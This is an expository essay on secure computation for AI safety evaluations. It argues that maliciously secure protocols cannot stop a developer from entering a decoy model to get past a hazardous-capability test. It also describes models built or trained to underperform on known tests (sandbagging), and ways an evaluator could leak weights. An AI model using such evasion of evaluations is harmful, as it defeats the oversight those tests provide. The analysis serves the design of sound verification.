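# Why maliciously secure computation cannot stop a party from substituting its model input

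## Evaluating a secret model with secret questions

Secure computation, also called multiparty computation (MPC), is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private data and learn only the agreed output. The field goes back to a puzzle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their fortunes to each other. One newer use is AI safety testing. The developer supplies a model and an outside evaluator supplies the test questions. Neither sees the other's input, and both learn only a score or whether the model passed. Input substitution means entering something other than the data a party really holds or was supposed to use, such as a different model in a safety test.

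### Why each side has something to hide

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large file of numbers adjusted during training until the model answers well. Anyone who copies the file has most of what they need to run the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe what an owner could lose. They cite an estimate that training a leading commercial model cost tens of millions of dollars, and a leaked copy gives others the benefit of that spending. Governments and laboratories also treat the theft of weights as a national security problem, because a thief could misuse the model. Owners keep the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of a model's layers) secret for commercial reasons, and they keep the details of their safety measures secret because those details help people get around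 the measures.

The evaluator's need to keep its questions secret is easier to overlook than the developer's need to keep its model secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the problem to an exam whose questions a student has already seen, where a perfect mark means little. Such leaks are often unintentional. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, cite a survey that found researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to closed models by running their tests through interfaces whose terms did not rule out training on users' text.

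Deliberate cheating is the harder case. The standard precedent is Volkswagen, whose diesel engines ran software that recognised the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and kept emissions low only during the test. In *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) prove a lemma showing that an AI model can be built to do the same. For any finite test, they construct a model that gives the right answer to every question on the test and a wrong answer to every other question. An owner that knows the questions can therefore, in principle, get any result it likes.

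A model's owner usually wants a low score on a test of hazardous capability. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a particular reason to hide the test, since a developer could train its model to underperform on the tasks it expects. The questions can also be dangerous in themselves, because a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain a good deal of information about cyberattacks.

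The stakes are higher for both sides when the parties are rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) requires any evaluation under a treaty to protect weights and prompts, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists both state and corporate secrets among the things an inspection must not expose. There is some basis for suspecting that a rival would take a model's weights if it could. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that three US agencies had named six China-based firms as running large campaigns to extract capabilities from American models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so these campaigns copied capabilities through outputs rather than stealing weights, but a competitor willing to run them would presumably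 want the weights too.

Bucknall and colleagues call the resulting conflict a mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ be what the model owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires from the owner. Likewise, let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty. The second overlap is less obvious, because the owner has no real need to read the questions. But the owner does want assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, which exposes the questions.

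For a long time, evaluating a proprietary model meant that one side had to reveal its secret. Either the evaluator sent its questions to the owner's servers and trusted a promise not to keep them, or the owner handed over its weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes every AI evaluation before 2026 this way. That is about right for proprietary models but slightly overstated in general, since anyone can download an open-weight model and test it in private. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed report of the pilot announced by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. In the pilot, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark without Google seeing the prompts or the evaluators seeing the weights. The pilot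 relied on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can produce a signed report of what was loaded into it, so it also depended on trusting the chip's maker.

A neutral third party could also take the model and the questions, run the test and announce the result. But two rival states may not be able to agree on a third party, or on whose chips to use. Secure computation is appealing in that situation because it replaces the third party with a cryptographic protocol.

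### What the parties compute, and what they learn

The parties first agree on a function, a public rule that turns inputs into outputs. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, writes the two-party case as $f(x, y) = (f_1(x, y), f_2(x, y))$, where $x$ is the first party's private input, which only that party knows at the start, and $y$ is the second party's. When the protocol ends, the first party learns its output $f_1(x, y)$ and the second learns $f_2(x, y)$. The two outputs may be the same, or one party may get nothing. In the millionaires' problem, $x$ and $y$ are bank balances, the function compares them, and both parties receive the name of the richer one.

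In an evaluation, the owner's private input is the set of weights $w$, and the evaluator's is a list of questions $x_1, \dots, x_t$ with their correct answers. Rajore and colleagues use the model's accuracy as the function to compute. The computation scores each of the model's answers 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, then divides the sum by $t$. The protocol reveals only this final figure, not the individual answers. Both parties usually know the model's architecture, because they need to know which calculation they are carrying out.

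The owner's and the evaluator's computers exchange messages that look random, without the help of a trusted party. The protocol is secure if it has the same effect as handing both inputs to an incorruptible outsider who returns only the outputs. The output can still reveal something about the inputs. If two millionaires compute which of them is richer, the poorer one learns a lower limit on the other's fortune, and no protocol for that function could prevent it.

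This works on real language models, but it is slow and requires heavy data traffic. When Rajore and colleagues ran Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on a private test of 5,153 samples, each sample took about 12.3 seconds under secure computation against 0.05 seconds without protection, roughly 230 times as long. The two machines exchanged some 199,000 gigabytes over the whole test, or nearly 39 gigabytes per sample. These figures are from 2024, and the field has advanced since. Their system also assumed that both parties would run the protocol faithfully, which rivals have no reason to assume. Work without that assumption now extends to language models too. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) cites SMASH, a framework for large language models that its developers designed to withstand malicious parties.

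### How badly a party may behave

Cryptographers describe the behaviour a protocol can withstand by imagining an adversary that controls one or more of the parties.

A semi-honest adversary follows every instruction, which in Lindell's definition includes entering its actual input, but it tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A protocol secure against this adversary prevents accidental leaks between parties that more or less trust each other.

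A covert adversary will cheat if it thinks it can do so unnoticed. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced a notion of protection in which the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, such as one half or nine tenths, though an undetected attempt may succeed.

A malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending malformed messages or lying about intermediate results. A protocol is secure against such an adversary if no deviation gains it anything it could not have gained with a trusted third party running the computation.

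Aumann and Lindell proposed the covert model for diplomacy, among other settings, reasoning that institutions cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught cheating. A state with a strategic weapon at stake might accept some embarrassment. Buchsbaum and colleagues advise using protocols with malicious security wherever possible, and rivals would naturally demand such protocols for an evaluation.

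### Four cryptographic tools

A commitment is a short value that fixes a secret without revealing it. When a chess game was adjourned overnight, the player to move used to seal the next move in an envelope, so that the opponent could not read it and the player could not change it. A cryptographic commitment is likewise hiding (the value leaks nothing about the secret) and binding (nobody can open it to a second secret). Unlike the envelope, it needs no arbiter to keep it safe. A 32-byte commitment can fix hundreds of gigabytes of model weights.

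A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature came from that signer and that the data has not changed since. Trask and colleagues describe a hardware example in which the manufacturer of a secure chip signs a certificate for the chip's own public key, so that a stranger anywhere can tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery. A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true, which still depends on the signer.

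Secret sharing splits a value into pieces that are meaningless separately. To share the number 80 between two computers, we can give the first a random number from 0 to 999, say 613, and the second 467. The two add up to 1,080, and dropping the thousands leaves 80, but either number alone could belong to any secret. The computers can also calculate with their pieces. If a second number is shared the same way, each computer adds its own two pieces, and the results are shares of the sum. To multiply two shared numbers, the computers have to exchange messages. A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, so two parties can run one this way while neither can read it. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2022) applies the idea to test data, which each participant splits into two shares for two servers.

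A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Buchsbaum and colleagues give an example from nuclear disarmament. Inspectors need to confirm that an object a state presents as a warhead is real, but the state will not let them study its design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston devised a proof that confirms the object is a warhead without revealing the design. Inside a secure computation, a party uses such proofs for a more modest purpose, to show that it calculated its messages as the protocol prescribes without revealing the data it used.

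### A model that scores 80 and a model that scores 30

Suppose two rival states agree to restrict any AI model that scores above 50 out of 100 on a test of hazardous capability. A laboratory in one state owns a model that scores 80. The other state acts as evaluator, and it has shown nobody the test questions it wrote. The laboratory also has a model that scores 30, which might be a copy saved early in the same training run. Such a copy would have the same architecture and fit the same protocol.

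Write $M$ for the model that the owner enters, $T$ for the evaluator's test and $s(M, T)$ for the score. The two sides agree to compute

$$f(M, T) = \begin{cases} \text{above} & \text{if } s(M, T) > 50 \\ \text{below} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and both receive the answer. They choose a single word over the score itself because scores carry information. As Buchsbaum and colleagues warn, an owner that collected the exact scores of many models could gradually work out what was on the test. The evaluator insists on malicious security, and the protocol provides it.

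If the owner enters the model that scores 80, the output is "above" and the restrictions apply. The owner has never seen the questions, so it cannot have trained that model to fail the test. But it could enter the weaker model instead, and Bucknall and colleagues observe that owners may have an incentive to swap versions between an evaluation and the product they release.

So the owner enters the model that scores 30. It then computes each message exactly as the protocol prescribes, gives only valid proofs, and makes no attempt to learn the questions. The output is "below", and the laboratory goes on using the model that scores 80 without restriction. The owner is not semi-honest in Lindell's sense, because it has not entered its actual input. But the evaluator asked for and got a protocol that is also secure against a malicious party, which may deviate from the protocol in any way. Has the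 owner broken any guarantee that this protocol gives?

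## What malicious security promises, and why it allows any input

An owner who submits the wrong model does not break any guarantee. A protocol with malicious security only has to match an imagined trusted party, which cryptographers call the ideal functionality. Anyone could give that trusted party the wrong file too, so doing so does not count as an attack.

Even if cryptographers had chosen a stricter definition that required the owner to enter its real model, no protocol could satisfy it unless the evaluator had some evidence from outside the computation. The proof is short and needs no cryptography, but it is easier to follow after seeing the standard definition in full.

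### The ideal execution

Lindell describes a run with the trusted party as a fixed series of steps. Let the owner be the first party, with input $x$, and the evaluator the second, with input $y$. An adversary controls the owner.

1. Each party has its input. The adversary also has an auxiliary input $z$, which stands for anything it has learned elsewhere, such as in earlier runs.
2. The evaluator sends $y$ to the trusted party. The adversary may send $x$, or some other value of the same length, or a message that aborts the run. It can base this decision on $x$ and $z$. Write $x'$ for the value it sends.
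3. If the adversary aborted, the trusted party tells the evaluator so and the run ends.
4. Otherwise the trusted party computes $f_1(x', y)$ and $f_2(x', y)$ and sends $f_1(x', y)$ to the adversary.
5. The adversary answers "continue" or "abort". If it continues, the trusted party sends $f_2(x', y)$ to the evaluator. If it aborts, the evaluator learns only that it did.
6. The evaluator outputs what it received. The adversary outputs anything it can efficiently compute from $x$, $z$ and $f_1(x', y)$.

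The ideal party lets the adversary see its result and then stop the evaluator from getting its own, because no two-party protocol can, in general, guarantee that both sides get their outputs. If the ideal execution were perfectly fair, no real protocol could match it, so Lindell's ideal execution allows this unfairness.

A party can send another value in step 2 because even a trusted party could not prevent it, not because real protocols are weak. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, points out that a party can change its input before the protocol begins, whether or not there is a trusted party to help. Goldreich does not count anything that is unavoidable with a trusted party as a breach of security. In the two-party case, this leaves a dishonest party two ways to misbehave, choosing its initial input and aborting. Canetti (2000), in *Security and Composition of Multiparty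 Cryptographic Protocols*, likewise lets the adversary in the ideal process modify the inputs of the parties it controls.

In the textbook example, two people want to find out which of them earns more without revealing anything else. One enters the largest salary the program accepts and then follows every instruction, so the protocol outputs that this person earns more. A trusted friend who collected the two salaries on slips of paper would have given the same answer. If an application depends on true inputs, its designers have to add a way to enforce them, such as having the protocol check a signature on each salary.

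The requirement that $x'$ have the same length as $x$ does little to protect an evaluator from a substituted model, because the laboratory's two models share an architecture and so their weights have the same length.

### The definition in symbols

In the real execution there is no trusted party. The evaluator follows the protocol $\pi$, and the adversary $A$ sends all of the owner's messages, using any strategy it can carry out in polynomial time. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter $n$, a number that sets the strength of the cryptography, much as the length of a key does.) Let $\mathrm{REAL}_{\pi,A(z),i}(x,y,n)$ be the pair made up of the honest party's output and the adversary's output, where $i$ is 1 or 2 according to which party the adversary controls. Let $\mathrm{IDEAL}_{f,S(z),i}(x,y,n)$ be the corresponding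 pair when an adversary $S$ deals with the trusted party. The protocol $\pi$ securely computes $f$, with abort, if for every $A$ there is an $S$ such that, for both values of $i$,

$$\{\mathrm{IDEAL}_{f,S(z),i}(x,y,n)\}_{x,y,z,n} \overset{c}{\equiv} \{\mathrm{REAL}_{\pi,A(z),i}(x,y,n)\}_{x,y,z,n}$$

where $x$ and $y$ have equal length. The symbol $\overset{c}{\equiv}$ means that the two sides are computationally indistinguishable. If we give an efficient algorithm a sample from one side or the other, the probability that it answers "1" differs between the two cases by at most a negligible amount, one that eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$.

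In words, for every attacker on the real protocol, some attacker that interacts only with the trusted party could achieve the same result. The definition covers privacy because the pair includes the adversary's output. An attacker that learned too much could output what it learned, and no $S$ could reproduce that. The definition also covers correctness because the pair includes the honest party's output.

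When the adversary controls the owner, $x$ is only a string that the adversary knows, and $S$ can send the trusted party a different input, $x'$. The evaluator then receives $f_2(x', y)$. The definition doesn't require anyone to compute $f(x, y)$. As Lindell puts it, "correctness is judged relative to the actual input sent", which here is $x'$, the party's effective input.

Lindell shows how much this freedom allows with an example from oblivious transfer, a small protocol used to build larger ones. A sender holds two values, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and a receiver holds a bit $\sigma$ (0 or 1). The receiver should learn $x_\sigma$ and nothing about the other value, and the sender should not learn $\sigma$. In Lindell's absurd protocol, the sender sends $x_0$ and the receiver outputs it. A receiver that wanted $x_1$ gets the wrong value, but the protocol still satisfies the equation above. If the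 adversary controls the receiver, $S$ asks the trusted party for $x_0$ and passes it on. If the adversary controls the sender, $S$ gives the trusted party the pair $(x_0, x_0)$, so the receiver gets $x_0$ whatever it asked for, as in the real run. This second simulation succeeds only because $S$ may substitute an input.

Lindell's definition excludes such protocols by separately requiring $\pi$ to compute $f$, meaning that two honest parties must get the correct output for their inputs. An evaluation protocol must therefore work for every honest owner, including one who has only a weak model.

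### How a security proof finds the effective input

A cryptographer proves a protocol secure by constructing a simulator $S$. The simulator runs a copy of the adversary $A$ internally and sends it messages that look as though they came from the honest party. Lindell lists three things the simulator must do. It must give $A$ a convincing imitation of a real run, extract the effective input that $A$ is using, and make the imitation agree with the output for that input. Extraction is necessary because the trusted party returns nothing until it has an input from each side. $A$ never states its input, so the simulator has to work it out from the protocol messages $A$ sends.

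Lindell shows how to recover an adversary's input in a properly designed oblivious transfer. The case where the adversary controls the receiver is simpler. Yao's general two-party protocol uses one oblivious transfer for each bit of one party's input, so a method that recovers a receiver's bit could recover a whole file of model weights, bit by bit.

The arithmetic takes place in a group where raising a number to a power is easy and finding the power afterwards is infeasible. Both parties know a number $g_0$. The receiver picks secret exponents $b$ and $\alpha$ and sends

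$$g_1 = g_0^{\,b}, \qquad h_0 = g_0^{\,\alpha}, \qquad h_1 = g_1^{\,\alpha+1}.$$

It also gives a zero-knowledge proof, based on its knowledge of $\alpha$, that $h_0$ and $h_1$ have this form. To ask for $x_\sigma$, it picks a random $r$ and sends $g = g_\sigma^{\,r}$ and $h = h_\sigma^{\,r}$. A little algebra shows how $g$ and $h$ are related:

$$\sigma = 0:\; h = g_0^{\,\alpha r} = g^{\alpha}, \qquad\qquad \sigma = 1:\; h = g_1^{\,(\alpha+1)r} = g^{\alpha+1}.$$

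The sender does not know $\alpha$, so it cannot tell which of these holds, and the receiver's choice stays private. In Lindell's proof, however, an ideal functionality checks the zero-knowledge proof, and the receiver must give that functionality $\alpha$. The simulator plays the functionality when interacting with $A$, so it sees $\alpha$ and tests whether $h = g^{\alpha}$. If the equation holds, the simulator sets $\sigma$ to 0, and otherwise to 1, and it sends this bit to the real trusted party. This ability exists only inside the proof, and no participant in an actual run has it.

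The rule assigns a bit to every pair the receiver could send, including malformed ones, since any pair with $h \neq g^{\alpha}$ counts as a 1. The bit depends only on the pair sent, so a receiver that was instructed to request $x_0$ but sent a pair with $h \neq g^{\alpha}$ has the effective input 1. Its messages don't reveal the original instruction.

The same is true of a substituted model. A simulator that extracted the laboratory's input in the example would recover the weights of the model that scores 30. The weights of the model that scores 80 did not affect any message, so no amount of computing power could recover them from the messages. Goldreich describes a standard construction for malicious security in which each party first commits to its input, but a laboratory that wants to enter the weaker model can commit to that model.

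### Why no protocol can do better unaided

So far, we have shown only that the standard definition permits input substitution. We still need to show that a protocol built to a different definition could not prevent it.

Let $M$ be the model the owner really uses and $M'$ a decoy. Take any protocol, with any number of rounds and any cryptography. Let $V(M, M')$ be everything the evaluator has at the end of a run in which the owner really uses $M$ but runs the honest program on $M'$. This includes the test, the evaluator's random choices, whatever it knew beforehand, and the messages it received. Then $V(M', M')$ is what the evaluator has after a run with an honest owner of $M'$.

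We can compare the two runs message by message. The owner's program computes its first message from $M'$ and some random choices. The program and the model are the same in both runs and the random choices follow the same distribution, so the first message also has the same distribution. The evaluator computes its reply from that message and from its own data, which do not differ between the runs, so the reply has the same distribution too. The owner's next message depends on $M'$, its random choices and the messages so far. The reasoning repeats for each message until the protocol ends, and $M$ never enters into it. So $V(M, M')$ and $V(M', M')$ have the same distribution. For any test $D$ that the evaluator might apply to what it has seen,

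$$\Pr[D(V(M, M')) = \text{reject}] = \Pr[D(V(M', M')) = \text{reject}].$$

An evaluator that wants to reject substituted models must therefore reject honest owners of those same models equally often.

The two probabilities are exactly equal, even if the evaluator has unlimited computing power. Longer keys, additional rounds, and more zero-knowledge proofs about how the owner computed its messages make no difference. The owner's proofs all verify because it did compute its messages from $M'$ as the protocol prescribes.

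The result depends on three premises.

1. *The protocol accepts every well-formed input.* If the protocol rejects $M'$, the equation still holds, but now both runs end in rejection. That is acceptable only if honest owners have no business entering $M'$ in the first place, for instance because a genuine input would carry a signature that $M'$ lacks. Lindell's requirement that honest parties get correct outputs rules out rejecting $M'$ when the agreed function is simply "score this model". The parties would have to agree on a different function, with a check built into it.

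2. *The evaluator starts with no data tied to the real model.* The argument assumed that the evaluator's prior knowledge was the same in both runs. Suppose instead that the owner had earlier published a value computed from $M$. An honest owner of $M'$ would have published a different value, so the two runs would no longer look alike. Weaker evidence can also help. If a company sells access to a model and its customers find it highly capable, a very low score will look suspicious. A state that has kept its model secret gives its rival no such clue.

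3. *The owner can run the honest program on another input.* For this it needs a decoy and control over what its computer loads. The decoy need not even be an earlier copy of the model. A file of random numbers in the right format would be a well-formed input, and it would do very badly on a test of hazardous capability. Control over what the computer loads is harder to take for granted, since the parties might agree to use hardware that restricts or reports it.

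Any remedy for input substitution must make at least one of these three premises false, whatever cryptography it uses. An evaluator can therefore check a proposal against the premises before studying its details.

### The laboratory with two models

All three premises hold in the example of the two rival states. The protocol computes "above" or "below" for any model of the agreed architecture. The evaluating state has no information about which model the laboratory uses. The laboratory has both models and runs its side of the protocol on its own machines.

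We call the models $M_{80}$ and $M_{30}$ after their scores. In the ideal execution, the laboratory sends $M_{30}$ to the trusted party, which runs the test, finds a score of 30, and returns "below" to the laboratory. The laboratory answers "continue", and the trusted party then sends "below" to the evaluator. In the real protocol, both parties get these same outputs, as malicious security promises. The answer "below" is correct, because it is $f(M_{30}, T)$. The evaluator wanted $f(M_{80}, T)$, which is "above", but the laboratory did not give the protocol $M_{80}$.

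Now imagine 100 laboratories that all enter a copy of $M_{30}$. Fifty have no other model, and the other fifty secretly use $M_{80}$. The evaluator devises a rule that flags suspicious runs based on everything it saw during them. If the rule flags 10 per cent of the honest laboratories, it will on average flag five honest laboratories and five dishonest ones, which is no better than selecting ten laboratories at random. A rule that reliably caught all fifty substitutions would also flag all fifty honest laboratories.

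Replacing the protocol with a human inspector whom both states trusted completely would not help either. The laboratory would give the inspector a drive containing $M_{30}$, and the inspector would run the test and truthfully report "below". Secure computation removes the need to find such an inspector, but it provides no way to know what is on the drive.

### Should correctness rule this out?

A reader might naturally object that a protocol has given an incorrect result if it reports "below" for a laboratory using $M_{80}$, and that a guarantee of correctness should rule that result out.

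Correctness does exclude a good deal. Canetti describes two parties who each hold one bit and want to learn whether the bits differ. In a naive protocol, party A sends its bit to party B, and B announces the result. A dishonest B can look at A's bit and then announce whichever result it prefers, and that result will be "correct" for some bit that B might have held. The protocol does not violate secrecy either, because each party could work out the other's bit from its own bit and the result. Yet B completely controls the outcome. Lindell gives a similar reason for not defining correctness as the mere existence of some input that fits the output. The ideal execution prevents B from choosing the result this way, because B must send its bit before it learns anything.

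Malicious security guarantees that the output follows from an input the party actually supplied, and that the party supplied it without knowing the other side's input. It does not guarantee that this input describes the party's real situation. A stricter definition could require the output to be $f(M, T)$ for the model $M$ that the owner really uses, but no protocol can satisfy it while the three premises hold. The evaluator's output is part of what it has at the end of the run, so the equation above applies to it. When an honest laboratory owns only $M_{30}$, the output must be "below". By the equation, the output must be "below" equally often when a laboratory uses $M_{80}$ but enters $M_{30}$, yet the stricter definition requires "above" in that case.

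### Would covert security catch it?

Covert security seems promising because it is about catching cheats. Aumann and Lindell write $\varepsilon$ for the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat, and a protocol's designers can set $\varepsilon$ as high as they wish.

Aumann and Lindell define successful cheating as doing something that is impossible in the ideal model, so sending a different input does not count, because the ideal model allows it. One of their formulations explicitly separates the two by adding a "cheat" instruction to the ideal execution. A party that sends this instruction obtains the honest parties' inputs. The trusted party then tosses a weighted coin and, with probability $\varepsilon$, announces that the party has cheated. If the cheating goes undetected, the party may also dictate the honest parties' outputs. The formulation lists sending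 a different input of the same length as a separate option, alongside sending the real one, and no coin toss follows it. The detection probability $\varepsilon$ therefore does not apply to a substituted model, even when $\varepsilon = 1$.

Their general two-party protocol shows what the detection consists of. One party prepares $\ell$ scrambled copies of the circuit that computes the function, and the other has it open all but one to check that it built them correctly. The protocol also splits each input bit into $m$ random shares. The result is

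$$\varepsilon = (1 - \ell^{-1})(1 - 2^{-m+1}),$$

so that $\ell = m = 3$ gives a detection probability of one half, and $\ell = m = 10$ gives about nine tenths. Opening more circuits makes it more likely that the checking party will find one that computes the wrong function. A laboratory entering $M_{30}$ has no need of a faulty circuit, since the right function gives it the answer it wants.

Aumann and Lindell also require protocols to be detection accurate, which means that a protocol must almost never accuse an honest party of cheating. They require this because a party caught cheating could otherwise blame a fault in the protocol. A laboratory that runs the honest program on $M_{30}$ looks exactly like an honest owner of $M_{30}$, so a detection-accurate protocol must almost never accuse the laboratory either.

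In a stronger form of covert security, an honest party that detects cheating obtains a certificate that proves it to others. Malozemoff (2016) works on such protocols in *Efficient Secure Computation for Real-world Settings and Security Models*. A certificate could be valuable in a dispute between states, but substituting a model would never produce one.

### Would it help to know who aborted?

Under ordinary malicious security with several parties, one party can repeatedly make the protocol fail without the others finding out who is responsible. Identifiable abort lets them find out. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas define it in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* by making one change to the ideal functionality. The adversary may send the functionality "abort" with the name of a party the adversary controls, and all the honest parties then receive that name instead of a result.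 The functionality is otherwise unchanged, so the guarantee is the same as before when nobody aborts.

The laboratory in the example has no reason to abort. It has entered a model that scores 30, it receives the answer "below", and it wants the evaluator to receive that answer too. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*, by Cohen, Doerner and colleagues, guarantees that honest parties can agree on the identity of a cheat if the protocol fails to produce an output. Here the protocol produces an output, so that guarantee does not apply. Identification also adds little when there are only two parties, because an evaluator that did not abort knows that the other party did.

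Cohen and colleagues also study a weaker variant that identifies a cheater by revealing inputs to which the parties committed earlier. They first use it for tasks whose inputs are only random numbers, which the parties can safely reveal after a failure because they will never reuse them. A model owner can't safely do the same with its weights, since it entered the protocol to keep them secret. Even an owner willing to reveal its input after a failed run would reveal the input it had entered, so the evaluator would see a genuine copy of $M_{30}$.

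## What the owner can gain, and what the protocol still prevents

The laboratory may enter any model, but it has to choose one without seeing the evaluator's questions and use it for the whole run. It also can't change what the two sides compute. These limits don't stop the laboratory from entering a decoy model, but they rule out several other ways of cheating.

### Choosing a model without seeing the questions

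Suppose two companies send an auctioneer encrypted bids for a contract, and the higher bid wins. With some encryption schemes, anyone can turn an encryption of 100 dollars into an encryption of 101 dollars without knowing either number. A dishonest bidder could intercept its rival's encrypted bid, raise it by a dollar and submit the result. It would win every time, by only a dollar. A guarantee of secrecy alone would not rule this out, because the dishonest bidder would never learn what its rival bid.

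Malicious security prevents a bidder from basing its bid on a rival's, because in the ideal execution each bidder must send its bid before learning anything about the other's. Cryptographers call this property independence of inputs.

Independence prevents a model owner from fitting a decoy to questions it encounters only in that run. Buchsbaum and colleagues' lemma shows why this matters, since a model built around a known test can get any result on it. In the example of the two rival states, the constraint does not hinder the laboratory much, because a weak model will fail almost any hard test. It would hinder the laboratory more if the agreed function also required a good score on ordinary tasks, because the decoy would then have to do well on one group of unseen questions and badly on another.

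Independence holds within each run, but it protects less as results accumulate. Suppose the same two companies bid every week, and the rival always bids the same whole number of dollars between 1 and 1,024. If the other company bids 512, the result tells it which half of the range contains the rival's bid. The next week it bids the middle of that half, and after ten weeks it knows the exact figure. All ten auctions satisfy independence, because the standard definition lets an adversary use what it learned in earlier runs.

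An owner can exploit repeated evaluations more crudely by entering one model after another until one passes. If each of ten variants had an independent 20 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models now called LMArena, where some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. The paper showed, using real submissions and simulations, that this raises a developer's rating.

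### One model and one function per run

The protocol uses the same weights for every question in a run, so the owner cannot use $M_{80}$ for the ordinary questions and $M_{30}$ for the hazardous ones. If the evaluator splits its test into separate runs, however, malicious security does not stop the owner from entering a different model in each. Preventing that requires some link between the runs.

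Even within a run, designers have to enforce this consistency. Many two-party protocols with malicious security check scrambled circuits much as Aumann and Lindell's covert protocol does, but leave several copies unopened and run them all. Zhang, Blanton and Bayatbabolghani (2017), in *Enforcing Input Correctness via Certification in Garbled Circuit Evaluation*, point out that the party that prepares the copies, called the garbler, could then enter different inputs in different copies, so the protocol needs an extra mechanism to make them agree. Without it, a laboratory acting as garbler could obtain a combined result for several models at once, which the trusted party would never have given it.

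Opening copies also protects the function. In a protocol with malicious security, a laboratory that prepared circuits computing "always below" would have a negligible chance of getting them past these checks.

Zhang and colleagues describe a subtler attack, called selective failure, in which the garbler learns something from whether the other party can finish. For each bit of the other party's input, the garbler supplies two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1, and the other party gets the one it needs by oblivious transfer. A dishonest garbler makes the string for 0 invalid. The other party then has to abort if the bit is 0 but continues normally if it is 1, so the garbler learns one bit of a secret question. The remedy is to replace each bit with many random bits whose XOR equals it (the XOR is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise). Learning one of the random bits reveals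 nothing about the original, and the garbler has only a negligible chance of learning them all.

### What a false input gains

Zhang and colleagues identify two ways a dishonest party can gain by entering a false input. It can give the others a wrong result and perhaps still work out the true one itself. It can also choose its input so that the output reveals as much as possible about the others' inputs.

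A party that enters a false input can sometimes still work out the true result. For example, Alice and Bob want to compute their average salary. Alice earns 60,000 and Bob earns 40,000, but Alice enters 20,000. Both receive an average of 30,000, and Bob believes it. Alice doubles that figure, subtracts the 20,000 she entered and finds that Bob earns 40,000, so she knows that the true average is 50,000.

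If the protocol reveals only who earns more, Alice can enter her real salary of 60,000 and learn whether Bob earns more than that. She can instead enter 35,000 to learn whether he earns more than 35,000. She chooses the threshold, but the output is still a single yes or no.

In the example of the two states, the false result is worth far more to the laboratory than any information. Unlike Alice, the laboratory does not learn the true answer, because the run shows only how $M_{30}$ performed. But it owns $M_{80}$ and can test it with its own questions.

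The laboratory could also enter models chosen to reveal something about the test. If each run has $R$ possible results, $k$ runs reveal at most $k \log_2 R$ bits. A result of "above" or "below" reveals at most one bit per run, while an exact score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values and reveals up to about ten bits.

### The evaluator can choose its questions

The evaluator can also substitute its input. The two states agreed on a test of hazardous capability, but the evaluating state could enter easy arithmetic questions instead. Almost any model would score above 50, so the protocol would correctly return "above", and the laboratory would face restrictions without being able to see why. A state that wanted to slow down its rival would have a reason to do this.

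The evaluator could also try to learn about the weights. It supplies both the questions and the answers that count as correct, so it could fill the list with copies of one question and a guessed answer. The verdict would then show whether the model gives that answer. An exact score would reveal more, because the evaluator could include one question once, a second twice, a third four times and so on. Ten questions would fill 1,023 places, and the number of correct answers, written in binary, would show which of the ten guesses were right.

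If each run outputs only a one-word verdict, stealing the weights this way is impractical. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits, and the evaluator gets at most one per run. One bit can still be sensitive, for instance if it shows whether a model has learned a particular state secret. The owner therefore has reason to limit the number of runs as well as the output, and to insist on some check of the question list, such as a rule against duplicates.

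Limiting the output does not prevent a false result. If the laboratory enters $M_{30}$, the word "below" misleads the evaluator as much as a score of 30 would.

### When rational parties tell the truth

A protocol cannot force parties to enter their true inputs, but they may choose to. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, give a case where the problem disappears. In an election, whatever a voter enters is that person's vote, almost by definition. But when a senator asks colleagues how they intend to vote on a bill, their answers may be quite different from their eventual votes. A model evaluation is more like the senator's poll, because what the owner later does may not match what it entered.

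Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, worked out when self-interested parties will be truthful. In their basic setting, each party holds a private bit and tells a trusted centre what it is, truthfully or not. The centre computes an agreed function of the declared bits and announces the result, which each party interprets using its true bit. Each party wants above all to know the correct value, and secondly wants the others not to know it. Shoham and Tennenholtz compare the parties to biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome and want the whole sequence in order to publish it, preferably without anyone else having it. A function is non-cooperatively computable if no party gains by lying when all the others tell the truth.

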